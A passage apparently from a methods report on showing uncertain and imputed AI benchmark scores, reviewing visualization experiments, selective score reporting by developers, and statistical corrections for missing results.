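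*Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians’ Understanding of Measurement Error* (Frans, Hummelen and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap in a task closer to judging a single estimated score. In the study, 230 clinicians in Norway and the Netherlands saw patients' scores on a screening test and estimated the probability that a patient's true score was above a cut-off of 60. They were more accurate with 20-dot plots than with text, error bars, violin plots or diamond-shaped plots. They then chose which of two departments to refer the patient to, and the study found no direct link between the display and the quality of this decision.

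One reason may be that no display did the necessary calculation for them. In one version, the specialist department had a 5-week waiting list and the general department a 30-week one, and a patient sent to the wrong department had to wait for both. The specialist department was therefore the better choice if the probability that the patient needed it was above one in seven, or about 14%. A clinician could correctly read a probability of 16% from the dots and still choose the general department because 16% sounds low.

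### Problems with how researchers test displays

In that example, the wrong choice hardly mattered. With a probability of 16%, the expected wait was 30.2 weeks for one department and 30.8 for the other. But the researchers counted every choice as correct or incorrect, so this mistake counted as much as one that made the patient wait many weeks longer.

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes dealing with such problems by calculating how well a perfectly rational person would do with and without the chart. The difference is the most that the chart's information can be worth.

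In their example, someone decides each evening whether to salt a car park. The person loses 100 points for not salting if it freezes, and 10 points for salting if it doesn't. The expected temperature is always 5°C, but the uncertainty varies, so the chance of frost is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often. Without a chart, the best policy is never to salt, which loses 8.0 points per night on average. With a chart that shows the uncertainty, a rational person salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses 5.7 points on average. The chart can therefore reduce the average loss by at most 2.3 points per night. A one-point difference between two displays would be a large effect, although it looks tiny next to the 100-point penalty.

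A chart showing only the expected temperature would be useless here, because it would show 5°C every time. An experiment comparing it with a HOP would mostly measure the effect of the missing information rather than how well people read HOPs. The correlated seawater task has this flaw, since only the HOPs showed the correlation.

Wu and colleagues also applied their method to the sports and bus-stop experiments and found that different measures or payoffs would have improved both designs. These are still among the better studies. According to surveys that Wu and colleagues cite, most experiments on uncertainty displays have no well-defined decision task. In those experiments, researchers measure how accurately people read values from a chart, or ask people how satisfied or confident they are. Hullman and colleagues avoided confidence ratings because there is no correct amount of confidence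 to compare them with.

The advantage of a display also depends on how badly people do with the alternative. HOP viewers had similar errors in the seawater and sports experiments, at 9 to 13 points for two chemicals and 14 for the teams. With error bars or intervals, the average error was 38 to 60 points for two chemicals but only about 15 for the teams. The sports participants may have coped better with intervals because they had 32 scored rounds, saw the result after each one and had to pass two attention checks. The comparison is rough because the two studies calculated average errors differently, but it suggests that HOPs may help much less when people have some practice with intervals.

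### Choosing a display for a capability report

Companies often publish system cards as PDFs, and benchmark charts spread online as screenshots. An ordinary PDF or a screenshot shows only one frame of a HOP. Hullman and colleagues published an animated PDF of their paper, but they instruct readers to open it in Adobe Illustrator and click on the plots. A screenshot of Cedar's fourth frame would show Cedar at 61 and Dogwood at 52, with no sign that the 61 is a random draw, and would be more misleading than a plain dot at 50.

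A designer could print the frames side by side instead, but people in the seawater experiment watched a median of 89 frames per chart, and a page has no room for 89 small charts. Ten would fit, but they give the very imprecise estimates described above. A designer could also overlay all the frames in one picture. If several models have estimated scores, though, readers can't tell which of Cedar's scores goes with which of Dogwood's. Separate dotplots have the same problem. A dotplot of the difference between the two models keeps the pairing, but a chart with ten models would need 45 of these dotplots to cover every pair.

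A single estimated score has no such connection to lose, so a 20-dot plot is probably the best choice when readers need to judge how likely the model is to pass a certain score. It works on paper and did well in the study of clinicians, whose task was similar. A chart with dozens of estimates may have room only for error bars. HOPs make more sense on interactive websites, especially for comparing several uncertain scores. Researchers have also tried them for imputed values.

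Dotplots and HOPs also need more information than the ends of an interval. For the ECI, the designer can use the posterior draws and add the scatter of actual scores around the curve. For BenchPress, the designer could take past errors, including whether each prediction was too high or too low, adjust them for Cedar's risk score and add them to the estimate of 50. This would be more accurate than the bell curve used here, because BenchPress's errors don't follow one.

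No display can correct a wrong distribution. In the earlier ARC-AGI example, where the expected score was 72%, a designer who leaves out the scatter would put only one of the 20 dots below 60%, instead of three or four. A reader can count those dots correctly and still greatly underestimate the risk of a low score.

The centre of the distribution can also be wrong. Dogwood's unpublished Repair score was 48, but the crude estimate was 63. If that estimate had the same standard deviation as Cedar's, a HOP would show 48 or lower in only about three frames out of 100.

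## Experiments in which some plotted values were imputed

Few researchers have tested how readers combine measured and estimated scores in one chart, though the two deserve different amounts of trust. *Visualization of missing data* (Alsufyani, Forshaw and Johansson Fernstad, 2024) surveyed the field and found only six evaluations of displays for missing data. Its list doesn't include the most relevant experiment, which Sarma, Guo and colleagues (2022) describe in *Evaluating the Use of Uncertainty Visualisations for Imputations of Data*.

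### Averages and trends in scatterplots

Sarma and colleagues made scatterplots of 50 points, split evenly between two colour groups. They removed the x or y value of 30% or 50% of the points, with a chance of removal that depended on the group. The values were therefore missing at random in the statistical sense, because the visible colour groups explained the pattern. A point missing either coordinate can't be plotted, so 15 or 25 points disappeared from the chart unless the researchers imputed the missing values. They used multiple imputation, with 50 plausible values for each missing one.

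In one example, the complete data had a slope of 0.32. Leaving out the incomplete points reduced the slope to 0.13, while imputing the missing values gave 0.30.

Each participant saw one of six displays. Measured points were always filled circles, and the displays differed in how they treated the missing ones:

- no mark at all, which served as the baseline
- a hollow circle at the average of the imputed values
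- a hollow circle with a 95% interval
- a density plot
- a gradient plot
- a HOP with 50 frames, each showing one imputed value for every gap

The 202 participants, recruited online in the United States, first read a short explanation of their display and did a practice task with feedback. They then typed the average of x or y for eight charts and adjusted the slope of a line to match the trend in another eight. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. All participants, including the baseline group, knew what share of the data was missing.

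The researchers measured bias and precision. If the correct average is 45, guesses of 51, 52 and 53 are biased but precise, while guesses of 35, 45 and 55 are unbiased but imprecise. The table shows the results for averages. The middle columns give the estimated probability that a typical participant did better with the display than with the baseline, but not how much better.

| Display | Less biased than baseline | More precise than baseline | Confidence of 3 or more |
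|---|---|---|---|
| No imputed values (baseline) | – | – | 64% |
| Average only | over 99% | 60% | 52% |
| 95% interval | over 99% | under 10% | 31% |
| Density plot | over 99% | under 10% | 38% |
| Gradient plot | over 99% | under 10% | 46% |
| HOP | 95% | under 10% | 33% |

The baseline group underestimated the averages most, even though they knew that data were missing. Telling readers about a gap does not seem to be enough for them to correct for it. Every way of showing imputed values reduced the bias, and people who saw intervals may have had none, but their answers also varied more. Compared with hollow circles alone, intervals had a 98% probability of reducing bias and an 87% probability of making answers less precise.

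This is a mixed result for anyone who wants to add error bars to estimates. If answers are unbiased but scattered, the average across many readers will be about right, but a single reader may be far off. Hollow circles alone removed part of the bias without making answers more scattered.

For trends, the results depended on how much data was missing. People overestimated the slope with all six displays. The table again gives the probability of doing better than the baseline.

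| Display | Less biased, 30% missing | Less biased, 50% missing | More precise, 30% missing | More precise, 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 88% | 28% | 38% | 39% |
| 95% interval | 24% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Density plot | 23% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Gradient plot | 64% | 22% | 2% | 35% |
| HOP | 59% | 91% | 79% | 99% |

When half of the points had missing values, intervals almost certainly made trend estimates worse, and HOPs were the only display that probably helped with both bias and precision. Sarma and colleagues suspect that people struggle when a chart shows many separate distributions at once. Estimating a trend involves all the imputed points, while estimating the average of x involves only those with a missing x value, about half of them. HOPs may have done better because their frames have no extra marks.

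From 15,000 candidate charts, the researchers also picked 16 for which the incomplete and the imputed data gave clearly different answers. Showing estimates would help less on a chart where the missing points resemble the rest.

### Which quantity the intervals showed

Sarma and colleagues call their bars 95% confidence intervals but describe them in two inconsistent ways. They describe the displayed bars as running between the 95% bounds of the distribution of imputed values, which makes them similar to prediction intervals for the missing value. But their account of the calculations uses the standard error of the average imputed value as the measure of uncertainty.

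With 50 imputed values per gap, the second kind of bar would be shorter than the first by a factor of √50, or about seven. If Cedar's missing Browse score had a standard deviation of 8.2 points, as in the earlier example, the first kind of bar would extend 16 points each way and the second about 2. The shorter bar would have little practical meaning, because it would show how precisely the computer had calculated an average, and anyone could shrink it by generating more imputed values.

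The longer bars seem more likely, because people who saw intervals were much less confident about averages than people who saw hollow circles alone. That difference would be odd if the bars had been barely longer than the circles. If the longer bars were used, the experiment tested roughly the kind of interval that an estimated benchmark score needs, though under a misleading name.

### Guessed values in line and bar charts

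In earlier experiments, Song and Szafir (2018, *Where's My Data?*) used simpler imputation methods and a wider range of marks. They showed 303 people charts of how many tweets someone had collected in each minute of an hour. They removed up to 30% of the 60 values completely at random and filled the gaps with zeros, the average of the remaining values, or a straight line between the neighbouring values. The instructions called the filled-in values "guessed".

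There were four experiments, one for each combination of chart type (line or bar) and task. Participants judged either which half-hour had more tweets on average or which had the larger rate of change. The averages differed by 2, 4 or 6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant saw 84 test charts, which included all seven displays for their chart type.

The imputation method clearly affected how accurately people judged averages. With line charts, they were right 81% of the time when straight lines filled the gaps, 77% with averages and 71% with zeros. With bar charts, they were right 75% of the time with zeros and about 80% with either of the other methods. When people judged trends, the method made no clear difference on line charts, but on bar charts they did slightly better with zeros, which surprised the researchers.

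Of the four experiments, only the one on averages in bar charts found that the display affected accuracy. Sarma and colleagues summarise the study as finding no effect of the display on accuracy, which is right for the other three experiments.

| How the chart showed guessed values | Correct answers | Perceived data quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured column | 83% | 4.7 |
| Column with error bar | 81% | 4.8 |
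| Column with gradient | 80% | 4.7 |
| Sketched column | 79% | 4.4 |
| Nothing | 76% | 3.6 |
| Dot with error bar | 76% | 4.3 |
| Column with dashed outline | 75% | 4.3 |

Readers were accurate when the error bars were on columns and inaccurate when they were on dots. Song and Szafir think a dot or a dashed outline among solid columns breaks up the chart, so people give the imputed values too little weight. This underweighting may also help explain why intervals reduced bias more than plain hollow circles did in the scatterplots, since a bar makes an imputed point harder to overlook. These results don't contradict the earlier advice to plot scores as dots, because the problem was probably the mixture of dots and columns.

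The error bars in these experiments showed the standard deviation of the recorded data, not how far an imputed value might be from the true one. If the number of tweets rises steadily over the hour, a straight line between neighbouring values fills a gap almost perfectly, but the error bar is still long because the data cover a wide range. The experiments therefore tested how people react to seeing an error bar more than how they use the information in it.

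Even so, error bars made the data look better. In the experiment on averages, people rated the data quality of line charts 4.5 when the line ran through the imputed points and their error bars, 3.9 when the error bars were shown but the line skipped those points, and 3.6 when the chart left the imputed points out. Error bars can apparently make even a bad estimate more credible, since lines with zeros in the gaps also got higher quality ratings with connected error bars than with other displays, although people who saw them answered correctly only 69% of the time.

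### Choosing stocks with incomplete data

Choosing a model from a capability report is more like choosing a product than estimating an average. Song, Fu and colleagues (2021) studied the most similar task in *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration*. They gave 18 people an imaginary sum of money and asked them to build a stock portfolio from 81 anonymised companies with seven numerical attributes, such as earnings per share. Participants could plot any two attributes on an interactive scatterplot.

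Nine participants saw a plot that left out any company lacking one of the two values, with a line of text giving the number left out. The other nine saw an estimate in place of the missing value, based on the three most similar companies and shown with an error bar. The two groups reported similar levels of mental demand (8.2 out of 10 without estimates and 7.3 with them) and frustration (5.0 and 4.9).

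The interviews and screen recordings showed larger differences. People without estimates often gave up their strategy because they couldn't make the comparisons they had planned. Six of the nine had trouble working out which companies or attributes were missing. People with estimates checked whether an imputed point followed the overall pattern, decided whether to accept it, and mostly kept to their plan. They also said they felt more confident about their choices.

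Nine people per group is too few for firm conclusions. The results also cover only how people worked and felt, not whether they chose good stocks. A reader who sticks to a plan because of poor estimates may be worse off than one who gives up.

Four people in the group with estimates wanted the range labelled as a 95% confidence interval. One said this label might make them more willing to pick a stock with an estimated value. But the bars showed a standard deviation. Even bars extending a full standard deviation each way would have contained only about 68% of normally distributed values, so the label would have encouraged too much trust.

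This group's confidence seems to conflict with the scatterplot experiment, where intervals made people less confident. The reason may be that people needed the missing values for different tasks. Someone can estimate the average of 50 points without noticing the gaps, and the bars then make it clear that the data are incomplete. But comparing two particular companies is impossible if one value is missing, so readers are glad to have even an uncertain estimate. Leaderboard readers are probably more often making this kind of comparison.

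### Gaps, zeros and explanations

Two older studies looked mainly at how to show that a value is missing, without a realistic estimate in its place. In one, *Visualizing Missing Data* (2005), Eaton, Plaisant and Drizd divided 30 people among three kinds of line graph. One plotted missing values as zero, another left a gap, and the third added a symbol that gave the reason for the gap. According to Alsufyani and colleagues, people could fail to notice that data were missing when the graph showed a default value instead. Some drew general conclusions even when they knew the data were partial. Participants preferred the version with reasons, but Song and Szafir report that the study found no significant differences between the three versions.

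An explanation may also make people bolder. *Effects of Visualizing Missing Data* (Andreasson and Riveiro, 2014) compared empty space, a fuzzy mark, and empty space with an explanation. People were significantly more confident in their decisions with the explained gap than with the fuzzy mark, and the explained gap also led to the most risky choices. It is hard to say whether the explanation helped without knowing if those risks were worth taking, but the result shows that disclosing a gap doesn't automatically make readers cautious.

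### Following a line past missing values

Parallel coordinates charts can also show a score matrix, with each benchmark as a vertical axis and each model as a line that crosses every axis at its score. Bäuerle, van Onzenoodt and colleagues (2022), in *Where did my Lines go?*, tested such charts with 732 people, using data on cars, penguins and other subjects. They randomly removed between five values and 70% of the values on an axis. Some charts left out the parts of lines next to missing values, some sent the lines to a separate axis for missing values, and some filled the gaps with estimates based on similar items, without showing how uncertain the estimates were.

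In one task, much like looking up a score, participants followed a marked line across several axes and read its value at the end. How the chart handled missing values made no significant difference. However, the researchers removed data from the axes along the way, so the task tested whether people could find a value despite gaps, not how they interpreted an estimate.

Another task was to find the line that differed most from the others. People were right 92% of the time when the chart left out missing values, 85% with estimates and 77% with the separate axis. The researchers made sure that the unusual line stayed on the chart, so the estimates didn't help with this task and probably made it harder. The same could happen on a leaderboard if the best model has a measured score but dozens of the scores around it are estimates.

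Participants also estimated how many values were missing on an axis. When imputed lines looked like all the others, participants could only guess, and their median answer was 25 too low. When imputed lines were dashed, it was 5 too low. Dashed lines had no significant effect on the other tasks, unlike the dashed columns in Song and Szafir's experiment. A mark that works on one type of chart may therefore not work on another.

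### How these tasks compare with reading a leaderboard

None of these researchers studied people reading AI leaderboards. But a leaderboard ranks named models by score, so its readers probably want to know a particular model's score, which of two models is better, or which model is best. The table compares these questions with the tasks in the experiments.

| Reader's question | Closest test with missing or imputed values | Main difference |
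|---|---|---|
| What would Cedar score on Browse? | Bäuerle and colleagues: read a value at the end of a line | The gaps were along the way |
| Is Cedar better than Dogwood? | Eaton and colleagues: compare points on a line graph | Gaps or zeros, no realistic estimates |
| Which model is best? | Sarma and colleagues: find the extreme value, in a pilot | Small, noisy study |
| Which model suits my needs? | Song and colleagues: choose stocks | 18 people, no measure of good choices |
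| How have scores changed over time? | Sarma and colleagues: estimate a trend | Made-up data without named items |

Sarma and colleagues deliberately did not test how people read and compare single values. They argued that these tasks are trivial when the value is there and impossible when the chart leaves it out. When the chart shows an imputed value with its uncertainty, the task becomes judging a probability from a single distribution, which earlier experiments had already covered. This was sensible for their study, but it means that the best experiment on imputed values did not test the tasks for which a capability report most needs such values.

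Uncertainty matters much less for estimating an average than for comparing two models. Suppose a chart shows 50 models, 25 of them with estimated scores that each have a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the average of all 50 scores has a standard deviation of only 8.2 × √25 / 50 = 0.8 points. Someone estimating this average can ignore the error bars with almost no loss of accuracy, but someone comparing Cedar with Dogwood faces the full 8.2 points. An experiment on averages can therefore show that error bars distract people, but it can hardly show how useful they are for comparing two models.

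The pilot study included a task in which participants looked for the extreme value. It used a real dataset with 20%, 30% or 50% of values missing and three displays: no imputed values, averages only, and averages with intervals. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the displays and dropped the task. They had expected this result because imputation matters for the task only if the extreme value is missing, and extreme values are the hardest to estimate accurately. But the pilot's results were noisy, so this is weak evidence that displays make no difference. On a leaderboard, a strong new model can easily lack a score, so the extreme value may be missing fairly often.

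Participants in the scatterplot experiment also had good reason to trust the estimates. Sarma and colleagues told them that the imputation method was appropriate, which was true because the colour groups explained which values were missing. The researchers excluded data missing not at random because such data would need more complex methods. Song and Szafir removed values at random, as did Bäuerle and colleagues. None of these three experiments shows what readers do when the estimates are systematically too high, as they can be when developers withhold disappointing scores.

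Finally, real capability data have more gaps than the data in these experiments. About 77% of the cells in the BenchPress matrix were empty, so if a chart of a typical benchmark included all 84 models, about 64 of the scores would be estimates. Sarma and colleagues tested up to 50% missing values. Bäuerle and colleagues stopped at 70% because they thought imputation made no sense beyond that. A report can avoid the problem by plotting fewer models, but the experiments provide little evidence about charts on which most values are estimates.

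### Trends and averages across many models

The scatterplot results are most likely to apply to benchmark charts when a reader wants an overall picture. Suppose testers run an expensive benchmark on five large models, which average 60%, and skip five small models, which would have averaged 30%. The true average is 45%, but a reader who sees only the measured scores would estimate it at about 60%. If the chart adds estimates that average 32% for the small models, the plotted scores average 46%. Scores are missing here in the same way as in the experiment, because model size is known and explains which ones are missing. Showing the estimates as plain hollow dots would probably be enough to reduce the reader's error.

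A chart of scores against release dates resembles the trend task. If older models have no scores on a new benchmark, leaving them out could make progress look faster or slower than it was. However, the evidence for adding estimates is weaker for this kind of chart. Hollow dots probably helped when 30% of the points had missing values, but not when half did. At that level only HOPs looked promising, and they can't be used in printed reports because they are animated. Readers overestimated the slope with every display.

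The report could print the average or the trend, calculated from the multiple imputations, with its own interval. Readers would then not have to combine dozens of error bars by eye.

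## When scores are missing for a reason

BenchPress's 90% intervals come from its errors on published scores, so they apply to missing scores only if those scores are similar to the published ones. They may differ, because a developer can hold back a poor result, and a new model can lack scores while also being unlike any model tested before.

### A rule that hides low scores

Suppose a group of similar models should score 50 on a coding test, judging by their other results. Their true scores vary around 50 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. Developers publish only scores above 50.

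The published scores then average 56.4, because the mean of the upper half of a bell curve is 0.8 standard deviations above the middle. An estimator fitted to these scores gives 56.4 for every missing one. The published scores have a standard deviation of 4.8, compared with 8 for the full set, so the usual 90% interval, 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, runs from about 48.5 to 64.3.

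| Kind of score | True average | Error of the estimate, on average | Share inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 56.4 | 0 | 93% |
| Nobody ran the test | 50 | 6.4 too high | 54% |
| Developer ran the test and withheld the score | 43.6 | 12.8 too high | 15% |

If you check this estimator by hiding published scores, you won't find a problem. The interval contains slightly more of the hidden scores than it should, and the median error is 3.5 points. For the scores developers withheld, the median error is 11.8 points. If developers published every score, the median error would be 5.4 points, so withholding makes the estimator look more accurate than it would be with complete data.

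Conformal calibration, the method behind BenchPress's intervals, would make the problem slightly worse. It would tighten the interval until it held exactly 90% of the published scores, leaving only about 4% of the withheld ones inside. Collecting more published scores wouldn't help either, since they would only confirm the 56.4.

A milder rule distorts the published average less, but it doesn't make the estimates of the withheld scores more accurate. If developers withhold only scores below 42, the worst sixth, the published average is 52.3, which is close to the truth. But the withheld scores average 37.8, and the estimates for them are 14.5 points too high on average. Real developers presumably don't apply a strict cut-off, and a looser one would produce a smaller gap.

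### Statistical corrections for missing results

If testers skip a benchmark mainly for small models, an analyst can give more weight to the few small models that have scores. This reweighting works when recorded facts, such as model size, explain why scores are missing. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, simulated cases where recorded facts don't explain the gaps.

In the simulation, the chance that a result was recorded depended partly on a hidden factor that was strongly correlated with the result (0.9). Howe found that in the region where few results were recorded, the 90% intervals from a group of neural networks contained 64.4% of the true values. The networks were all trained on the same unrepresentative results, so their predictions agreed and gave no sign of the error. Reweighting lowered the figure to 43.1%, even though Howe supplied the exact recording probabilities.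 Reweighting gave extra weight to the few results from that region, which were the least representative.

A method that the economist James Heckman published in 1979 did much better. It fits one equation for the result and another for whether the result gets recorded, and estimates how the unexplained parts of the two are correlated. Its intervals contained 88.9% of the true values. But it needs a variable that affects whether a result is recorded without affecting the result itself. When Howe removed this variable, that share fell to 40.3%.

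Benchmark data have no obvious variable of this kind, although Howe suggests that conference page limits or dataset release dates might serve. Howe also tried the method without one on results from Papers with Code, a collection of scores from machine-learning papers. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation hit its limit of plus or minus 1, a sign that the data could not determine it. The other estimates differed even in sign. The correlation was 0.87 for one pair of image benchmarks, meaning that published results were better than expected, and −0.90 for machine translation. Analysts therefore can't reliably calculate from published scores alone how far selection has shifted them.

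### Evidence of selective reporting

The most detailed evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

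Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had an interval of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

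The gain in practice is uncertain. The paper gives a simulated benefit of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of its authors, including the lead authors, work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, though they disclose their own submissions to the site. The number of private versions shows that companies could choose among them, but the scores of Meta's and Google's unpublished versions are unknown.

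*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying in an interview that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. This breaks the basic assumption that all the scores in a row of a score matrix belong to the same model. An estimator would combine the best results of several versions, so its predictions for the missing scores would not describe any real model.

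Developers have plenty of room to choose which scores they report. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, and only 10.3% of the possible configuration-benchmark pairs had scores. In the paper's data from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, 64.2% of the pairs had scores, across 605 configurations and 14 benchmarks. Some of the difference arises because the developer-reported data covers more benchmarks, many of which a developer would have no reason to run.

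Developers can also choose the settings for each test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel et al.) reports that 96.5% of the results in its data lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them, and the problem was worst in developers' own reports. Readers usually can't tell whether a developer tried several settings and kept the best.

It isn't clear how exposed BenchPress is to this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write in one place that about half of their scores come from outside the model's provider, and in another that about four in five come from the provider's own materials. The second figure would leave much more room for selective reporting.

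Ho and colleagues looked for signs of selective reporting or special preparation for popular tests, and found no clear effect. Using benchmarks from 2024 or later, they estimated each model's ability twice, once from nine benchmarks that at least one large developer had reported and once from ten that none had. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to between two and three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain this, they also divided the benchmarks at random many times and often found differences of similar size, with p-values from 0.1 to 0.37.

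This is some evidence that developers' favourite benchmarks don't greatly exaggerate their models' abilities. But 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the test wasn't designed to find individual withheld scores. Many of the results came from Epoch AI's own runs or outside leaderboards, where developers have less control over what appears. The comparison would also barely change if a developer hid one bad result on a benchmark it normally reports.

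None of these studies counts how many scores developers have withheld because they were low. The Arena evidence makes selection hard to dismiss, but how much error it causes on ordinary benchmarks is unknown.

### Models that are stronger than earlier ones

Estimates can also fail when every developer is completely open, because a new model may differ from those the estimator learned from. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested this with 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. Each method had to predict a new model's score on the whole benchmark from that model's answers to 50 questions, and could use data from other models that had answered every question.

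The researchers first chose the new models at random, so the methods had usually learned from similar models. In a harder version, each method learned from the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The researchers repeated each version 100 times. The table shows the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | New models chosen at random | New models stronger than earlier ones |
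|---|---|---|
| Average of the 50 answers | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on the 50 answers | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Matrix completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Prediction corrected by the 50 answers | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression was among the best methods for familiar models but among the worst for stronger ones. It had learned from weak models how answers to 50 questions relate to the full score, and that relationship didn't hold for strong models. More data about the new model hardly helped regression. With 200 questions, regression's error was still 11.1 points, while the simple average's error fell to 2.0.

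Only the method in the last row still beat the simple average overall. It predicts the new model's answer to every question, checks those predictions against the 50 real answers, and adjusts the total for the mistakes it finds. If the predictions are useless, the method does about as well as the simple average.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also measured how often a new model got the same questions right and wrong as earlier models, beyond the overlap expected by chance given their overall scores. Prediction errors were generally larger for models with less overlap. A model's score can therefore be hard to predict because its pattern of right and wrong answers is unusual, even if the model isn't especially strong.

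These errors don't carry over directly to BenchPress, which predicts from other benchmarks instead of a sample of questions. The jump from the weaker half to the top 30% is also larger than the usual step from one frontier model to the next. But the matrix completion in this experiment relies on the same kind of simple pattern as BenchPress, and item response theory, which is closer to the ECI's formula, did much better. That is a reason to compare the two approaches on new frontier models, though one experiment within single benchmarks isn't enough to show which is safer.

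Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model whose pattern of strengths has no close match in the matrix. They suggest using the model's size, architecture or training data to find matches instead. This would be difficult for many commercial models because developers keep these details secret. Only 25 of the 84 models in the matrix have a published size.

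### Safety and dangerous-capability tests

General ability predicts scores less well on some kinds of test. The typical benchmark in the BenchPress matrix has a correlation of 0.97 with its closest match. A safety score from the OLMES test suite has a correlation of only 0.62 with its closest match, the programming test HumanEval. This is the lowest such correlation among the 132 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos could compare. The closest match accounts for about 94% of the variation between models on the typical benchmark, but only 39% on the safety score.

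A low correlation makes sense for a test of behaviour. Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends partly on how its developer trained it to respond, so two equally capable models can differ a lot. Still, this is only one safety benchmark, and predictions from HumanEval had a median error of 5.8 points, not far above BenchPress's overall 4.6. The models may have had similar safety scores, in which case an estimate could be close to the true score and still be little help in telling which models are safer.

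Tests of dangerous capabilities are different because they require skill. A model that is good at programming and long tasks will probably also be better at finding security flaws. CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in the BenchPress matrix, is not among the five benchmarks with the weakest correlations. General ability may therefore be a reasonable first guide to such scores, but there is little data on high scores, where estimates matter most. Ho and colleagues note that most of their scores on Cybench, another cybersecurity benchmark, were clustered near the bottom. A curve fitted to low scores gives little information about how quickly scores rise once models become competent.

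Published scores may also underestimate what a model can do. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers differ considerably in how they report chemical and biological tests. Many reports gave only basic information about how testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, so readers couldn't tell how close the scores came to that ability. An estimator trained on such scores will predict the result of similar testing, which could be well below what a determined user could achieve.

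Selection could work in the opposite direction on these tests. Developers get good publicity from a high score on a programming test, but a high score on a biological weapons test may bring restrictions. If developers withheld worrying results, the missing scores would tend to be higher than the estimates.

Gaps in safety data can also reflect what developers consider worth publishing. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, covering topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' own reporting was sparse, and it was declining for bias and environmental impact. In interviews, developers said they gave low priority to disclosures about matters such as costs and data sources unless these helped with sales or legal compliance. A missing safety score may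 therefore mean that nobody considered the test worthwhile. Even then, there are few scores to learn from, and the developers who published them may differ from the rest.

### What the usual checks can fix

Defenders of estimated scores can point to four safeguards, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

Hiding known scores tests whether benchmarks predict each other. It can expose a benchmark that others predict poorly, such as the OLMES safety score, if enough models have published results on it. It also fairly shows how accurate the estimates are when scores are missing for reasons unrelated to their values, such as a test being too expensive to run on every model. But it can't detect withheld scores, as the invented coding test shows.

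When BenchPress predicted new models' scores using only earlier models and five known scores, its typical error stayed below 5 points. This is good evidence that an ordinary new release doesn't cause the kind of failure that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos included only models with more than 20 published scores, so the test left out the sparsely reported models that most need estimates. This test can't detect withholding either, because both the known scores and the scores to be predicted had to be public.

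BenchPress's risk scores can flag unusual cases before anyone runs a test, and they should lead to wider intervals for a model with no close match. But BenchPress learns what counts as risky from errors on published scores, and none of the inputs to its risk scores indicates whether a developer has hidden a result.

Of the four safeguards, only new measurements can reveal withheld scores. Suppose outside testers choose ten models at random from those in the invented group that nobody has tested, and run the coding test on them. If the 90% intervals were sound, about one of the ten scores should fall outside its interval, but under the developers' rule, four or five would. With sound intervals, four or more would fall outside by chance only about once in 80 times, so testing even ten models can expose a serious problem.

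The same ten results can also help correct the estimates. They would average 6.4 points below their estimates, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, so an analyst could lower the remaining estimates by that amount. The same principle made the last method in Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's experiment work. Withheld scores need a larger correction, which testers can find only if they test some models whose results were withheld.

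How the testers choose the cells matters because if developers decide which models or benchmarks outsiders may test, the new scores can have the same bias as the old ones. Running five informative benchmarks on a new model, as BenchPress's developers propose, shows how the model compares with others. But if the published scores on a sixth benchmark are inflated, the estimate for that benchmark will still be too high.

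Better publication rules would reduce the need for corrections. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the result of every version a company submits. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that developers announce in advance what kinds of test results would indicate a substantial increase in risk. If such an announcement named the benchmarks, readers would notice when an expected score was missing.

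### Sensitivity ranges

When outside measurements aren't available, an analyst can report a sensitivity range, which shows how the estimate would change under different assumptions about the missing score. Medical statisticians do the same in clinical trials when patients drop out and nobody knows whether they did worse than those who stayed.

For Dogwood's missing Repair score, the crude estimate was 63, but the developer was hiding a true score of 48. Suppose the ordinary 90% interval extends 13.5 points each way, which is typical for BenchPress. The analyst can move the whole interval down using the shifts from the invented coding test.

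| Assumption | Estimate | 90% interval, moved down |
|---|---|---|
| Developers don't select which scores to publish | 63 | 49.5 to 76.5 |
| Developers publish only better-than-expected scores, and nobody ran this test | 56.6 | 43.1 to 70.1 |
| Developers publish only better-than-expected scores, and Dogwood's developer withheld this one | 50.2 | 36.7 to 63.7 |

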